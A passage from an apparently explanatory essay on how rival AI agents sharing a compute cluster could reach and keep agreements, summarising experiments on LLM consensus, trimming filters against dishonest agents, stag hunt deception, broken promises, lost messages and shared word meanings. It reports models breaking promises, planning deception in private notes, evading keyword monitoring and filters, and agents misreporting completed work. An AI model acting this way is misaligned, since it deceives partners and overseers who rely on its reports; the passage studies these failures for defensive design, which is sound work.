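3. During a long interruption, both agents stay in their own halves and start no new joint projects. Meters that neither controls keep a record.
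4. When contact returns, each agent hands over its records and pays for any breach they show. Neither counts a response that the agreement allowed as a breach.
5. If contact doesn't return within, say, 200 periods, all duties that depend on later payment or reports end. The agents settle their debts regularly, so that neither owes the other much at that point.
6. The duties pass to any new model, copy or owner that takes control of the machines, and no update may remove them from the record.

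The fifth term sets an end date, which could encourage B to cheat shortly before it. The risk is smaller here because contact may still return in time, and the record would then expose B. If the owners expect to lose contact permanently, they should complete any exchanges while they can still check them.

An agreement can also expire on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. Forethought mentions the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the countries didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. An expiry date limits the harm from bad terms, but it gives each side a reason to build up its strength before the renewal talks. The parties also have to be able to talk when the date arrives, so they need to agree in advance whether the terms continue or end if they can't.

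## How reliably do present AI agents reach and keep agreements?

Language models do not reliably reach or keep agreements. In recent experiments, groups of models failed to agree on a number even though the choice made no difference to any of them, and models broke promises they had just made. Some of these failures disappear when ordinary code handles the step that went wrong.

An early test was GovSim, a simulation published by Piatti and colleagues in 2024, in which agents share a natural resource as A and B share a cluster. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) recounts that the agents frequently took too much and cooperation collapsed. It also cites work by Akata and colleagues in which models often stopped cooperating permanently after one betrayal. An agent like that would end the cluster agreement the first time it mistook a lost report for a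 breach.

### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) sets a much easier task. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group has to settle on one of these numbers. No agent gains more from one number than from another. In every round, each agent sends the others a number and a reason for it, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and one of them started with it.

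If every agent is honest, a few lines of code can get a group to agree on a number in one round by having each agent adopt the lowest starting number. The experiment used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, open models from 2025 with about 8 and 14 billion weights. With no dishonest agents, the groups succeeded in 41.6% of 600 games.

| Games without dishonest agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
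| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that some agents might be dishonest | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Most of the failures were stalls. The agents ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong number.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four dishonest agents to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B. Even one made the success rate collapse, again mostly because the group stalled. A suitable algorithm could have tolerated up to three, since they would make up less than a third of the group. The dishonest agents were also fairly restricted, because they had to send everyone the same message and couldn't block anyone else's.

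A stall harms A and B less than a false agreement, because both can keep the old division of the cluster. But if B prefers the old division, it can stall to keep it.

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points to one likely cause of the stalls. In standard procedures for servers, a value becomes final once a majority has accepted it. Language-model agents keep revising their answers as they read each other's reasoning, so a majority in one round may no longer exist in the next. A and B can avoid this by treating a signed acceptance as final, whatever either model writes afterwards.

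### A filter around the models

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, added a short piece of code that processes the incoming numbers before an honest model sees them. The code assumes that at most f agents are dishonest. In each round, it works in three steps:

1. It sorts the numbers from all the agents.
2. It deletes the f lowest and the f highest.
3. It passes the rest to the model, which then proposes its next number.

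Suppose at most two agents are dishonest (f = 2) and the numbers are 1, 20, 22, 23, 25, 27 and 49. The code deletes the two lowest and the two highest, so the model receives only 22, 23 and 25. If one of these came from a dishonest agent, at most one other number is dishonest, so at least one of the two deleted numbers on each side is honest. Dishonest agents therefore can't pull the others outside the range of the honest numbers.

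The researchers tested the filter with 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a 2024 model with about three billion weights. The dishonest copies had instructions to push the numbers up or down. The table shows how often the honest agents all ended with the same number, in ten games per condition. The temperature setting controls how random a model's answers are.

| Temperature | 2 dishonest, no filter | 2 dishonest, filter | 4 dishonest, no filter | 4 dishonest, filter |
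|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Without the filter, groups with six dishonest agents failed in every game, even with 20 or 30 rounds instead of 10. The filter also worked when f was higher than the actual number of dishonest agents. With f fixed at 6, the group always agreed, whether it contained zero, two or four dishonest agents.

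These dishonest agents were easy to counter because they didn't know about the filter and pushed towards the extremes, which are the values it deletes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an agent could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range. When each agent could hear only some of the others, the groups usually agreed without the filter, and it added little.

Plans and contract terms are also harder to sort than numbers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the same family of filters and accounts for how much confidence each answer deserves. The receiving agent judges this itself, because a dishonest sender could claim to be certain.

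The filter can't help when only A and B are involved, because deleting the lowest and highest of two numbers leaves nothing. It could help if the owners used a panel of language models as arbiters.

### An agent that announces one thing and does another

Researchers often study promises with a game called the stag hunt. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a version in which four players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Everyone earns 10 if all four hunt the stag. A player who hunts a hare always earns 3, and a player who hunts the stag earns nothing if anyone else hunts a hare. The game resembles the switch to a new division at noon, because everyone gains by acting together and anyone who acts alone ends up worse off.

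Honest messages greatly help agents cooperate. In a pilot study, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found that four different models never cooperated without messages, but cooperated 96.7% of the time when each could first send the others one word.

El Mir and colleagues replaced one player with a script that always announced "stag" and always hunted a hare. The main experiment used Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, and ran for 20 games of five rounds. The group could no longer succeed at hunting the stag, so the other players' best response was to hunt hares once the deception was apparent. They hunted the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and still 38% in the fifth.

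After the first betrayal in a game, Mixtral and DeepSeek always gave up on the stag permanently, while Qwen did so in only 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. Qwen and Llama earned an average of 0.45 per round, compared with 2.42 for Mixtral and DeepSeek. In one game, Qwen had lost four rounds in a row and still interpreted the repeated promises as a possible sign of growing trust.

Neither reaction is good on the cluster. An agent like Mixtral might never return to the agreement after a false alarm, and an agent like Qwen would let B exploit it. The owners should code a fixed response, such as the two-period punishment described earlier, instead of letting the model choose one each period.

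The researchers also changed who could see whose messages. In a ring, each player saw only its two neighbours' messages. In a star, the central player saw everyone's messages and the others saw only the central player's message. The table shows how often all four players cooperated when nobody was lying.

| Who sees the messages | Players told about the arrangement | Players not told |
|---|---|---|
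| Everyone sees everything | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapses because players worry about what they can't see, not because they lack information. That may be right, but the prompts also differed in other ways. Players who knew about the arrangement got an extra hint that ended, "Is it safe to cooperate?", and the others never learned how many players there were. Even when everyone saw everything, cooperation rates under the two sets of prompts differed by 30 percentage points.

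A liar did the most damage at the centre of the star. The other players then hunted the stag only 13% of the time. With the liar at the edge, they hunted it 28% of the time, about the same as in a star without a liar (24%). If A and B bring in more agents, each agent should therefore hear from all the others directly.

A group can also fail because its actions go wrong, even if the models reason well. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had a program reverse some players' choices in repeated stag hunts with seven models. The honest players became somewhat less willing to hunt the stag, but most of the fall in group success came directly from the reversed choices. If success requires four stag hunters and the program switches one of them to hare, the group fails whatever the others think.

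### Promises that models make themselves

The liar in the stag hunt followed a script, but in *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let models choose their own promises and then gave the models a reason to break them. Five copies of a model played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action, and chose its real action after hearing all the announcements.

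| Model | A game with few broken promises | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 96.7%, when diners split a bill |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, in the same effort game | 61.9%, when one player must bear a cost for the group |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when players fish in a shared lake | 98.6%, when a bar is fun only if fewer than half go |

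The dinner game, like the cluster game, is a prisoner's dilemma. Each of the five diners earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. GPT-5.2 broke nearly all its promises in this game, and every copy earned 2.

Llama broke 98.4% of its promises in the same game and earned 2.99. It repeatedly said it would order the expensive dish, then ordered the cheap one. A high rate of broken promises therefore doesn't always mean that a model is exploiting anyone, though A would still find it hard to plan around such a partner.

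In the cases where models broke the most promises, their private plans described breaking the promise beforehand more than 90% of the time. B's owner could check B's plans for this, but A never sees those plans.

How often the agents broke promises also changed over repeated rounds. In the dinner game, Claude broke every promise in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. In the game where one player has to bear a cost, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its promises at first and at least a third from the fifth round on. If B keeps its promises for a few periods, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will keep later ones, and a good record in one kind of agreement may not carry over to another.

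The one-shot games with assigned announcements, described earlier, can make models look more selfish than they are. Shi and colleagues found that models took a profitable deviation 72.9% of the time when it would not harm the group, but 38.4% of the time when it would.

In most of these cases, the models' written reasoning showed little sign that they knew they were breaking a promise. An owner who searched B's reasoning for words such as "deceive" would miss those cases. The ten-round games don't contradict this, because the researchers asked the models in those games to write down both what they would announce and what they would do.

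Agents can also misreport what they have done. *Empty Commitments* cites other research from 2026 in which agents claimed to have completed work they hadn't, or wrote reports that didn't match their action logs. A should ask for B's logs as well as its summary.

### Lost and delayed messages

There seems to be no published experiment in which rival agents make a promise and then some of their messages are lost. The closest is the prisoner's dilemma with delayed actions described earlier, in which moderate delays led GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to exploit each other more, but cooperation partly recovered at long delays. Nishimoto and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a simple program that usually copied its opponent's last move and otherwise defected more often as the delay grew. The recovery therefore needn't involve sophisticated reasoning.

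*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied lost messages on a much larger scale, but among agents that work for the same user. One agent plans a task, another does it, and others check the evidence and decide on the answer. In more than 29,000 runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages between the agents.

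Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed. The scoring was somewhat strict, because a run could fail for lack of evidence even if its answer was right. Agents in a single chain succeeded in 3.3% of runs with faults, compared with 53.0% when the working agent also sent its evidence directly to the deciding agent.

Switching to the layout with a second route rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%. However, the faults never affected the second route, and Zhou and colleagues found that recovery failed when the same fault affected every route. These results support the earlier advice to send copies of a report by different routes.

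When evidence arrived late or not at all, the failure was always immediately apparent, but when only part of it was missing, 76.2% of the failures weren't. In one run, the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. On the cluster, code should confirm that B's report contains every required entry before A's model reads it.

### When the same word means different things

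Suppose two AI agents, A and B, agree that either may borrow the other's idle machines. A considers a machine idle if it has no job. B considers it idle if its processor is doing almost nothing, even if it has a job that is waiting for data. If B starts a job on one of A's machines while A's job there is waiting for data, A will think B broke the agreement, while B will think it complied. Perfect logs and proofs wouldn't settle the dispute, because the agents agree on what happened and disagree only about what "idle" means.

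Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose to test for such differences in advance:

1. Both agents look at the same set of examples and judge whether the word applies to each. They can also give a neutral answer.
2. A public record stores their answers, so that anyone can check them.
3. The agents count how often one said yes and the other said no, and calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement.
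4. If the limit is low enough, and both gave definite answers often enough, they may use the word in important messages.

By the paper's formula, A and B would need 52 examples without a disagreement to be 95% confident that they disagree in less than 5% of cases. They would need 268 to be equally confident that they disagree in less than 1%.

In one experiment, two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion weights, learned to apply six labels to online content differently. Only the labels "benign" and "sensitive" passed the test. The copies disagreed 5.3% of the time with all six labels and 2.6% of the time with only those two. The final comparison used 50 examples, so the lower figure represents at most two or three disagreements.

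The approved vocabulary also needs regular retesting. In a simulation, the researchers changed what one agent meant by a word after the word had passed the test. Disagreement on approved words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%, then returned to about 2% when a retest removed the word. A and B should repeat the test whenever either owner updates a model.

The method tests single words, so two agents might agree on "high" and "risk" but not on "high-risk". It also assumes that B answers honestly, but B could judge the examples as A would and then use its own meaning later. Schoenegger and colleagues think present models probably can't plan such a deception. That seems too optimistic, since the auditing experiments described earlier show that models can learn to hide a goal, and B's owner could plan the deception for it. The public record would still help A in a dispute by showing how B had used the word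 before.

For important terms, the owners can often avoid the problem with a definition that code can check, such as "no job assigned for ten minutes". "Promise" itself is harder to define this way because models differ in whether they treat announcements as binding. When Shi and colleagues had different models play together, these differences led to gaps in earnings that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

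### Would stronger models do better?

None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in autumn 2026. The results on agreeing on a number are the most likely to be out of date, because they come from models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and the larger Qwen model succeeded four times as often as the smaller one. The label test used an equally small model that had been deliberately trained to disagree. Most of the models in the stag hunt experiments date from 2024, and their behavior may not carry over to newer models either. GPT-4o, for example, reacted to betrayal differently depending on the group it played in.

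Stronger models may not keep more of their promises. Shi and colleagues found that, in one-shot games, the larger of two Qwen3 models broke 56.6% of its promises and the smaller one broke 29.4%. GPT-5 broke 63.9%, compared with 55.5% for GPT-5-nano. This may be because more capable models are better at spotting when they would gain by breaking a promise.

The models in those games had instructions to maximise their own payout and none to keep their word. B might behave better if its owner told it to honour agreements. But A can't see B's instructions, and B's owner could change them after the agreement begins.
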